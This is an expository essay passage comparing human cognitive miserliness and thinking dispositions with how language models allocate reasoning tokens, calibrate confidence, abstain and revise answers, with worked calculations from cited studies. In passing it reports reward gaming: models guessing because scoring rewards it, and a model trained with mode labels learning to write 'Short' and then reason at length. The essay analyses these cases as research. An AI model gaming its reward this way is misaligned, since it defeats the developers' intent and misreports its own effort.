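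The second defense applies to a habit that covers many decisions, rather than to a single decision. Suppose the earlier figures for accuracy and effort still hold, and a person faces 99 decisions worth 1 unit each and one worth 200.

| Habit | Total expected value |
|---|---|
| Always answer quickly | 209.3 |
| Always deliberate | 84.1 |
| Deliberate only about the large decision | 257.3 |

Always answering quickly is much better than always deliberating, even though it handles the most important decision badly. Deliberating only on that decision beats always answering quickly by 48 units across 100 decisions, but the advantage disappears if checking the importance of each decision takes more than 0.48 units.

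This calculation supports Lieder and Griffiths when important decisions look like trivial ones, as when a doctor sees one dangerous symptom among many harmless ones. It supports Stanovich when a decision is obviously important, such as choosing a mortgage, because the effort of recognizing its importance can't excuse a careless choice.

The two sides also recommend different remedies. Stanovich would train people to consider alternatives, for example by having them practise the phrase "think of the opposite" until it comes to mind when they need it. Lieder and Griffiths would teach simple strategies that work well given people's limits, instead of trying to remove every departure from logic and probability.

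Changing the situation can make either kind of training unnecessary. Big Questions Online describes a savings plan by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi in which employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay raises into a pension. Their take-home pay never falls, so the extra saving does not feel like a loss. They also do not have to decide again at each raise.

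## How language models ration computation

People save effort because thinking takes time, occupies working memory and can feel unpleasant. Every token a language model writes takes computing time and costs its developers and users money, but the network does not tire as it writes, and working on a dull problem does not keep the model from a more attractive activity.

### Computation per token

A standard model does roughly the same amount of work for every token, whether the token belongs to a proof or a greeting. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model with about 32 billion parameters, would need about 64 billion operations per token:

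answer of 100 tokens: 64 billion × 100 = 6.4 trillion operations

reasoning of 5,000 tokens: 64 billion × 5,000 = 320 trillion operations

A language model does somewhat more computation per token as the text grows, because each token can draw on all the earlier ones, but it does not do more because a step is difficult. It therefore varies its effort mainly by changing how many tokens it writes. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) point out in *TRIAGE* that time, computation and price are roughly proportional to the number of output tokens, and they treat tokens as the counterpart of study time in research on human learning.

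*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a system can spend extra tokens: extending a single line of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and voting on them, and searching among partial solutions. The first is the closest to a person thinking for longer.

Even simple operations can need these extra tokens. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B (both from 2026), sequences of 20 to 60 letters, one letter at a time, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When the models had to answer directly, they gave the correct letter about as much probability as an uninformed guess would, and they relied too heavily on the last few letters. They did better when they could reason first, and gave nearly equal weight to every letter. In the reasoning the researchers inspected,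 the models went back over the letters and wrote out their counts.

People can keep track of incoming evidence like this without much thought, and practice makes many harder operations automatic. But when the models played ten games with feedback in one conversation, their direct answers became worse and more confident. A model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so it can't turn such experience into a lasting skill unless developers train it further.

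Working memory does not limit a model in the same way that it limits people, because a model can draw on everything in its context window, the text it can take as input. But each run of the network has a fixed number of steps, so the model often has to write down intermediate results before it can use them.

### What determines how long a model reasons

Training usually rewards correct answers regardless of length, so if long solutions are correct more often, training makes them more probable. Training can also lengthen answers without improving them. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes a flaw that Liu and colleagues found in a widely used training method. The method divided the correction for each response by the response's length, so it corrected each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. As a result, wrong answers tended to grow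 longer.

Some developers add a length penalty. A simple version multiplies the reward *r* by a factor slightly below 1 for each reasoning token:

reward = r × γ^K

Here *K* is the number of reasoning tokens. If γ is 0.9999, a correct answer keeps 90 percent of its reward after 1,000 tokens and 37 percent after 10,000. Like the resource-rational formula, this penalizes longer thinking, but it applies the same penalty per token to easy and hard problems. Standard training also limits response length. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer usually gets no reward, so reasoning at length carries some risk even without a penalty.

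After training, providers and users can still control how much computation a model uses. Many models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Some providers use a router, a program that sends easy questions to a quick mode and hard ones to a reasoning mode. Providers commonly charge by the token, but the price affects the model's behavior only if someone builds it into the training, the settings or the prompt.

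### Exams with a shared token budget

When several questions share a token budget, a model has to judge which are worth the effort. Suppose an exam has four questions and a limit of 6,000 tokens. The last column shows each question's expected points (its value times the chance of solving it) divided by the tokens it takes.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected points | Expected points per 1,000 tokens |
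|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4,000 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 90% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 3,000 | 80% | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2,000 | 80% | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The best plan is to skip question 1 and answer the other three, which uses the whole budget and earns 18.0 points on average. A model that works in order uses 5,000 tokens on questions 1 and 2, has too few left for the others, and averages 6.1 points. A model that splits the budget equally gives each question 1,500 tokens, which is enough only for question 2, and averages 3.6 points.

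Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems. The prompt gave the value of each problem and the total number of tokens available, and the models could work in any order. The models were two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3, all open models from 2025, and the 2026 preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

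The researchers estimated the effort on each question from labels such as "Q3" in the reasoning. They then calculated rank correlations between effort and each feature of the questions, controlling for difficulty when they measured the effect of position, and vice versa.

| Average over seven models | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
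| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in long exams, and how much a question was worth had almost no effect. They worked mostly in the printed order, with a correlation of .68 between that order and their own. Harder questions received more tokens, but this effect shrank as the exams grew. Fan and colleagues interpret the pattern as reactive, meaning that a model keeps going once it is working on a hard question but does not set aside more effort for it in advance.

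As a result, the models never seriously attempted many of the questions. The five open models did substantial work on 80 percent of the questions in the shortest exams and 40 percent in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions out of 10 and 4.7 out of 20.

Working in order does little harm if the early questions happen to be the best ones. To check this, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then ranked the questions by points per token, counting failed questions as worth zero points. In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions a model worked on overlapped with its highest-ranked questions by 59 percent, the same as chance, and with the earliest questions by 76 percent. About a third of the reasoning tokens went to questions that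 the same model had failed when given them separately.

Telling the models to plan their effort helped them reach more questions. In exams with 20 questions, the share that the open models reached rose from 40 to 54 percent. But the correlation between effort and point value fell from .16 to .08, so they spread their effort more evenly without directing it to the valuable questions. An even spread is the worst of the three plans in the example above.

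Question order mattered most when it conflicted with point value. In one version, where the easiest questions were worth the most points, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 points lower on a 100-point scale when the hard questions came first than when the easy ones did. Most of the open models scored about the same in either order. On a set of code problems, the four models tested followed the printed order almost perfectly and again nearly ignored point values.

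Two features of the experiment may have made rationing harder. The models were given a budget but no running count of how much they had used, whereas a student can look at a clock. The prompt also ended with the instruction to "think through each question carefully", which may have encouraged them to take the questions in turn. Neither feature explains why a question worth 15 points received hardly more effort than one worth 1. The study did not include human participants, who might also work in order, and all seven models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

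Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested planning separately, with 20 open and commercial models. Each model saw a set of problems and a token budget. Before solving any of them, it had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The researchers scored each plan against the model's own record of which of those problems it solved and how many tokens it used. The shortfalls were large and uneven. Scores dropped substantially when the token allowances were tight enough to constrain the plan, and budgeting errors remained even in sets that contained only problems the model had already solved. The models therefore ration tokens badly partly because they misjudge how many a problem will take, in addition to their habit of starting with the first problem listed.

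### Changing strategy as problems grow

Models do better at adjusting their method within a single problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, studied this with the Variable Attribution Task. Imagine a row of switches and a lamp that lights only when two particular switches are both on. The solver knows the rule and has a record of trials, and must work out which two switches control the lamp. With *N* switches, the number of possible pairs is

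N × (N − 1) / 2

Four switches make 6 pairs, and sixteen make 120. A solver can test each pair against the whole record, or use elimination, going through the trials one at a time and crossing off the pairs each trial rules out. For example, if the lamp lights while switch D is off, D can't be one of the two switches that light it, so the solver can cross off every pair that includes D. Elimination can be faster, but the solver has to keep track of all the remaining pairs.

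The researchers generated 3,000 problems with 3 to 16 variables and ten logical rules, and gave them to DeepSeek-V3 (2024), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B (2025). Another model classified the strategy in each response. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. They used elimination more often as the number of pairs grew, and slightly less often when there were more trials to read. DeepSeek-R1 was almost perfectly accurate throughout.

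Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning itself, since nobody had rewarded the models for saving computation. Their experiment is a weak test of that claim because it varied only the problem, and not the penalty for using tokens. If the models were weighing the benefit of more computation against that penalty, they should change strategy when the penalty rises and the problem stays the same. But they would also shift to elimination on large problems if it were more likely to produce the right answer there, since training rewards right answers, or if people who write out solutions to large puzzles tend to use it. Training also usually does reward saving computation, because it sets a maximum length.

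Their best evidence is that the models used elimination less for "exclusive or" rules, under which the lamp lights when exactly one of the two switches is on. Hu and colleagues explain that such trials rule out few pairs. That does not seem right. Suppose each switch is on half the time. An exclusive-or trial then rules out half of the wrong pairs on average. Under the "both on" rule, the lamp lights in a quarter of trials, which rules out three quarters of the pairs that share no switch with the right one, and stays dark in the rest, which rules out a quarter of them:

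1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8

Exclusive-or trials therefore rule out more pairs, but they never rule out a whole switch. The solver must track each pair separately, so avoiding elimination could still be sensible. However, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning length may reflect limits on how well a model tracks intermediate results rather than a deliberate use of resources. The task does show that models match their method to the problem, which is necessary but not sufficient for rationing computation well.

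### Overthinking and underthinking

A model overthinks when it writes long reasoning that adds little, and underthinks when it stops early on a problem that needs more work. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 33 models. The easy questions included how many centimeters long a one-meter steel rod is. Qwen3 models in thinking mode wrote an average of about 1,500 thinking tokens on these questions, while OpenAI's o3 wrote 235 and its open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 154 (all 2025 models).

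The hard questions were logic, graph and geometry puzzles and competition mathematics. Qwen3-14B solved 14 percent of them without thinking and 52.4 percent with it. The researchers had chosen the puzzles because a small thinking model did better on them than a much larger model that answered without thinking, so a large gain was expected. Its size still shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its reasoning mode is off.

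To measure both kinds of error, Aggarwal and colleagues gave less credit for a correct answer to an easy question the more thinking the model did. A correct answer got full credit with no thinking, 75 percent after 250 tokens, and none after 1,000 or more. They combined this with accuracy on the hard questions in a score that is high only when both parts are high. o3 scored highest, at 71.1 out of 100.

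The cutoff of 1,000 tokens is a choice about what thinking should cost, and a different choice would change which models seem to overthink. The study's figures allow a rough calculation of how many extra tokens a model spent for each additional correct answer. On the easy questions, thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) from 97.4 to 99.3 percent and used 706 tokens per question:

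706 / 0.019 ≈ 37,000 tokens per additional correct answer

| Model in thinking mode | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37,000 | 45,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 117,000 | 29,000 |

Qwen3-235B gained four times as much per token on the hard questions as on the easy ones, so it would have done better to move some tokens to the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gained slightly more per token on the easy questions. Its long answers to them may annoy a user who wants a quick reply, but they were not clearly wasteful compared with how it used tokens elsewhere. These gains are small in absolute terms, and a few grading errors could change them considerably.

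The features that made answers longer are better evidence of poor judgment. Models wrote much more when an easy question had a numerical answer, even if that answer was a simple fact, and the extra length did not improve accuracy for four of the five models examined. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the thinking by about 42 tokens. The models seem to have treated surface features as signs of difficulty, perhaps because so much of their reasoning training involved mathematics.

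A router can make this judgment for the model, but it also makes mistakes. When a trained router chose between the quick and thinking modes of several Qwen3 models, the average number of thinking tokens on easy questions fell from 1,544 to 876. A perfect router would have reduced it to zero. Accuracy on the hard questions fell from 45.9 to 41.7 percent because the router sent some of them to the quick mode.

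### Comparisons with human response times

Although models are poor at choosing between questions, they tend to write more on the problems that take people longer. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people to choose the better of two explanations for events in short stories, with 160 items in all. He also counted the reasoning tokens that seven reasoning models used on the same items. After he controlled for item length, because longer items take longer to read, the correlation between token counts and people's response times ranged from .23 for Qwen3-32B to .55 for GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025. Correlations of this size explain about 5 to 30 percent of the variation.

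People and models also found the same items difficult. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong. But the match in effort may not come from training to reason. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of .20 when prompted to think step by step, which was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's .33.

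A correlation with response times doesn't show that a model judges difficulty before it starts, because a problem with more steps takes longer for anyone who works through all of them, even someone who can't predict how long it will take. This explains how effort can track difficulty within single problems while the same kind of model wastes a budget shared across several.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether effort settings change how closely models' token counts track human response times. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six sets of reasoning problems. The correlation between average token counts and average human response times across the six sets was .89 at every setting. The setting had little effect on the number of tokens used, and almost none on arithmetic problems. Hu and Wang infer that the setting puts an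 upper limit on reasoning, while training determines how much of that limit a model uses.

This would also explain Kraishan's earlier result, in which an eightfold increase in the limit for Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its average use by only about 40 percent. But the data would look the same whether the model seldom reached the limit or the setting barely worked. To distinguish the two, researchers would need problems whose answers are long enough to reach the limit. The effect can also differ between systems. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that higher effort settings raised the share of one model's responses with visible thinking from 0 to 21.8 percent, so the setting influenced whether that model reasoned at all.

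### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make answers worse, an effect called inverse scaling. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how accuracy rises at first as reasoning gets longer, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. It also cites cases in which a model reached the correct answer, failed to confirm it, and kept reasoning until it reached a wrong one. Much of the added length in long solutions came from such revisions, which often began with the word "Wait".

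Comparing short and long answers can exaggerate this effect. Models write more on hard problems and get more of them wrong, so long answers would be less accurate on average even if the extra reasoning always helped. Making the same model reason for longer on the same problems gives more convincing evidence, but the result still depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that different kinds of post-training give models different "reasoning horizons". Models with a long horizon benefit from long reasoning on hard tasks, while those with a short horizon lose coherence and do better when they are brief. The paper also criticizes earlier studies for relying on older reasoning models.

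The same objection applies to using those studies as evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which may have longer horizons. But *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (September 2026) still lists lower accuracy among the possible results of a larger budget, and concludes that length alone does not improve accuracy. Extra computation helps when it generates different relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to choose among them. Otherwise, a model may only repeat or extend its mistake.

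### Training a model to ration its effort

If poor rationing comes from training that never rewarded good rationing, different training should improve it. Kassenaar and colleagues tested this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) that has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to begin every response with one of three words, NoThink, Short or Long, and then to reason accordingly. A correct answer earned a reward that depended on the chosen mode and the number of tokens:

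| Tokens after the choice | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

NoThink therefore gets the highest reward for solutions of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those up to about 3,000, and Long for anything longer. During training, the researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it ran past the limit for its mode, which was 1,024 tokens for NoThink and 3,000 for Short. An earlier version trained without these limits learned to write "Short" and then reason at length.

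The trained model chose NoThink mostly for the easiest problems in a standard mathematics test and Long mostly for the hardest, although it had never seen the difficulty ratings. It used 41 percent fewer tokens than before, and its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. It used 76 percent fewer tokens on easier school problems and 12 percent fewer on very hard competition problems.

The method failed on an arithmetic game in which extra tokens rarely turned a failure into a success. The model settled on a single mode because the game couldn't teach it when longer reasoning helps. So a model can learn to ration its effort, but only from problems that need different amounts of it. The successful result also came from one small model solving mathematical problems one at a time, and nobody has shown that the same training would help a model divide one budget among the questions in an exam.

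### Which part of miserliness carries over

Cognitive miserliness in people combines the effort of thinking, a tendency to avoid that effort, and poor judgment about when it is worthwhile. The effort has a limited equivalent in language models. Generating tokens takes time and money, and a maximum length can cut a solution short, but developers and users set most of these limits. When Qwen3-14B fails a puzzle in quick mode that it could solve in thinking mode, the failure resembles a person's hasty answer, but it is not evidence that the model avoids effort, because a person or a router chose the mode.

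Language models do not seem to have a general aversion to effort. A model that avoided effort would not write 1,500 tokens about the length of a steel rod or keep working on a hard question until its budget ran out. There is some evidence that models prefer to avoid tedious work in particular. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, then made them do the one they chose. For outputs of the same length, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

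This preference looks more like human boredom than an aversion to effort, which should make models avoid long creative tasks too. In models with a thinking mode, part of the difference arose because more capable models chose the longer creative tasks more often. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives easily explain these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The models may instead have copied the preference from people who complain about such work in the training text, but the study did not test this. In either case, the preference concerns which task a model takes on, and is little evidence of how long it reasons about the bat-and-ball problem.

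The evidence best supports the explanation that models misjudge where effort helps. They do this in the exams with a shared budget, in plans made before they solve anything, and when numbers or irrelevant options lead them to use extra tokens. Psychologists would call only part of this miserly, because models use too much effort as well as too little. People also misjudge where effort helps when they give a mortgage too little thought, but they have to decide under pressure from fatigue and competing goals, whereas most models have had little training in deciding how much effort to use. Kassenaar's small model improved once its rewards depended on that decision, which suggests that the weakness comes more from training than from a fixed limit on what a model can do.

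## Thinking dispositions in people and trained habits in models

People differ in how often they look for reasons they might be wrong before settling on an answer. In Stanovich's model, such habits belong to the reflective mind. Psychologists have to measure them separately from intelligence, usually with a questionnaire, to find out whether they explain errors that intelligence does not.

### Two dispositions and how psychologists measure them

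Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to consider other opinions, take account of evidence against one's own view, and postpone a conclusion when the evidence is incomplete. The psychologist Jonathan Baron named it. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recommend a scale of 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral point. One statement is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." Agreeing with it suggests a closed mind, so researchers reverse the score and give 6 points for strong disagreement.

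Need for cognition is the enjoyment of demanding thought, and researchers measure it with the same kind of ratings. Stanovich and Toplak say the statement "I enjoy working on 'mind-twister'-type puzzles", from a general personality questionnaire, is closer to need for cognition than to open-mindedness. Someone can enjoy hard puzzles without ever questioning their own political views.

### What dispositions add to intelligence

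Stanovich and Toplak report that an earlier 30-item version of their scale correlated with all 20 subtests of the CART, the broad rationality test. In 17 of them, the scale explained some of the differences in people's scores that cognitive ability did not, though this count doesn't measure how much it explained.

Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, reports effect sizes from a study of 216 American undergraduates. The students rated 52 statements about their thinking, 12 of which measured need for cognition, and he combined the ratings into one score. They also took tests of numeracy and general ability (vocabulary and inductive reasoning), and attempted 16 probability problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one type, people choose between drawing from 100 tickets with 9 winners and drawing from 10 tickets with 1 winner. The smaller set offers the better chance, but the students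 solved only 36 percent of these problems.

The table's last column shows how many standard deviations the number of correct answers rises for each one-standard-deviation increase in the measure, with the other measures held constant.

| Measure | Correlation with correct answers | Effect with the other measures held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking dispositions | .36 | .20 |
| General ability | .38 | .24 |
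| Numeracy | .39 | .20 |

Dispositions therefore predicted performance almost as well as ability did, though the amount they add is small. Their correlation of .36 means that alone they account for 13 percent of the differences between students, but Klaczynski's statistics imply that only about 3 percent is unique to them, compared with about 4 percent for ability.

The link between the students' other skills and their accuracy also varied with their dispositions. Among students one standard deviation above average in both ability and dispositions, an additional standard deviation of numeracy went with about 9 percentage points more correct answers. Among equally able students with low disposition scores, the difference was about 3 points and not statistically significant. Stanovich's model predicts this pattern, since a rule is useful only to someone who notices that it applies. But the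 interaction explained just 2 percent of the variation, and the study can't show that dispositions caused the better answers.

The evidence for need for cognition is weaker when researchers test it separately. In the study of 80 students in Lisbon by Ferreira and colleagues, it did not predict the average error on base-rate problems once the analysis included cognitive reflection and fluid intelligence. A sample that small could easily miss an effect of the size Klaczynski found. The result also depends on which bias is tested. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* describes a study by Toplak and colleagues in which intelligence predicted resistance to framing but thinking dispositions did not, and another by West and colleagues that found positive associations for both.

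### Problems with asking people about their own minds

A questionnaire about open-mindedness records people's opinions of it, which may differ from how they actually reason. Stanovich and Toplak found an example in their own scale. Some studies had reported correlations of −.50 to −.70 between scores on the scale and religiosity, suggesting that religious people were much less open-minded. But many of the statements in those studies asked whether people should revise their "beliefs" in response to evidence. A religious person might take this to mean their faith, while a secular person might think of something trivial, such as which shop has the better deli counter. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation in one study fell from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they didn't notice the problem when writing the statements, perhaps because they were all secular.

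More awkwardly, the scale does not predict myside bias, the bias most closely related to what it is meant to measure. People with high scores are about as likely as others to favor their own side when they produce or evaluate arguments. Baron's explanation is that people's answers show the standard they endorse, which they may follow on most subjects but abandon on the ones they care about. Stanovich and Toplak reach a similar conclusion and recommend giving people evidence against a belief they hold and observing how they respond.

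### Are dispositions part of intelligence?

In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, Baron (2018) defines intelligence as the set of general traits that help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those goals are. Perseverance and open-mindedness fit this definition as well as memory does, so he rejects the usual separation of dispositions from intelligence. He adds that intelligence tests don't exclude dispositions in practice, since doing so would require specialized laboratory tasks.

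Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. If it means what the tests measure, a clever person can have poor dispositions. Under Baron's definition, that person is less intelligent than their score suggests. But his point about the tests also matters for research, because a person who gives up early will probably do worse on both ability tests and reasoning problems. Researchers who control for ability may therefore remove some of the effect of dispositions, and an estimate such as Klaczynski's would then be too low.

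Baron divides thinking into search, which finds possible answers and evidence, and inference, which weighs them. Good thinkers search for as long as it is worth the effort, look for evidence on both sides, and don't favor the answer that already seems best. He describes a study by David Perkins and colleagues in which students wrote down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money would improve public schools. Most gave more arguments for their own side than for the other. When asked to try harder on both sides, they added few arguments for their own side and many for the other, so they already knew enough to argue against their own view but had not tried to until they were asked.

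Such habits seem to come partly from temperament. Ståhl and Turner (2021), in *Epistemic values and the Big Five*, asked 222 online workers and 345 students how important it was to them to base their beliefs on logic and evidence. The answers correlated .42 and .33 with the personality trait of openness to experience, and .24 and .22 with conscientiousness. Training can also affect these habits. Baron reports that a short course on open-minded thinking by Gürçay-Morris had some short-term success in reducing overconfidence.

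### What could fill this role in a model

Language models have no temperament, but post-training can give them stable habits. Four of these habits resemble parts of open-minded thinking: looking for alternatives, expressing doubt, declining to answer, and revising an answer after criticism. Johnson and colleagues' question "Could you be wrong?" resembles Perkins's request to try harder, because it prompts a model to raise objections it could have raised unasked. Researchers have more evidence about the last three habits than about looking for alternatives, partly because those three are easier to score.

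All three depend on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A person or model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers they give with 80 percent confidence are correct. People tend to be overconfident on difficult questions. But good calibration does not determine what to do with a doubtful answer. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (2016), Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues tested 250 people and distinguished a person's usual level of confidence from their control threshold, the confidence they require before they act on a decision. They proposed that lower confidence and a higher threshold both lead people to check for errors. If two people are each 60 percent sure, one who requires 50 percent confidence will act, while one who requires 90 percent will not.

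### Why guessing pays

The best-developed explanation for a model's threshold concerns how developers score answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 (2024) for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both pretraining and the training that follows it. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts, and a date that appears only once in the training text is hard to learn. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. This would happen even if the training text contained no mistakes, so the errors need not be copied from people.

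Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average by answering and none by declining, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining.

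Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a mistake:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero:

p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t

p − pt > t − pt

p > t

With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't agree with its own formula.) A model that is 60 percent sure should then decline, and one that is 80 percent sure should answer:

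0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

Many exams give students the same incentive to guess, although some, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have subtracted points for wrong answers. People also learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing, whereas Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always taking a test.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but it shows what maximizes a score, not how any particular model came to guess. A test given after training changes a model only through the developers, who choose their training methods partly to raise test scores. The link is more direct when reasoning models are trained, because a program often rewards only a correct final answer.

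### Declining to answer

If Kalai and colleagues are right, reasoning training could make models better at solving problems but worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this by testing 20 leading models available by mid-2025 on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Reasoning training made models worse at it by an average of 24 percent, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained to reason about.

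Reasoning training changes more than the scoring rule, so this comparison doesn't prove that the rule is responsible. But it does count against the idea that models guess because they aren't capable enough. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also counts against that idea. It reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but often fail to decline when it can't, which in people we would call a problem of disposition.

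OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 incorrectly, and declined 1. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 incorrectly, and declined 52. The table shows the points these same answers would earn per 100 questions under Kalai's rule.

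| Points lost per mistake | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 (threshold 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| 3 (threshold 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. But the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on only 46 percent of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of 1 point it would have scored higher by declining them all. Neither model was told about a penalty, and they might have behaved differently if they had been.

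The two models had similar accuracy scores but may not have known equally much. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the questions it declined and got just one in 25 right, it would have matched o4-mini. Accuracy alone makes a cautious model look less knowledgeable than it is.

Such differences seem to persist in 2026 models. The testing company Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of its failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The website Live in the Future reports the company's rates as 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, although the three models had similar scores, from 57 to 60, on the company's general index of ability. These figures are second-hand and come from one test, so they are weaker evidence than the SimpleQA results.

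### Changing an answer

A model that answers too readily might still be open-minded if it revised its answers well. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, had chosen the same latitude or the other one, or they withheld the other model's choice. The researchers had made up this other model. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

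People remember their earlier answers, so an experiment can't hide those answers from them as it can with a model. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, although it had received no new information.

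In another experiment, Gemma had to identify which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and its own correct answer 8.8 percent of the time, so it was not simply copying the visible answer.

Yet Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. The right amount follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the confidence one already has with the strength of new evidence. Suppose that a model is 80 percent sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time chooses A:

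new confidence in B = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount after opposing advice. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence to about 37 percent and make it switch to A. After agreeing advice, the change was only 1.1 times the correct amount.

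The clearest mistake involved an adviser with an accuracy of 50 percent. On a question with two options, such advice is no better than a coin toss, so it should have no effect. But when the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its hidden answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also kept their answers more often when they could see them, and GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice. Sticking with a visible choice resembles a known human tendency to favor options one has already chosen. The response to advice does not resemble myside bias, which would give agreeing evidence the greater weight. (Yielding to a user's opinion is a related habit with its own likely causes in training.)

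These results also show a problem with treating open-mindedness as a willingness to revise. When its answer was hidden, Gemma was too easily persuaded by the standard of Bayes' rule, but it would look very open-minded on a questionnaire, which gives more points for greater willingness. Baron's own account handles this better, because its standard is fair inference and appropriate confidence, not as much revision as possible.

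### Ability and disposition in models

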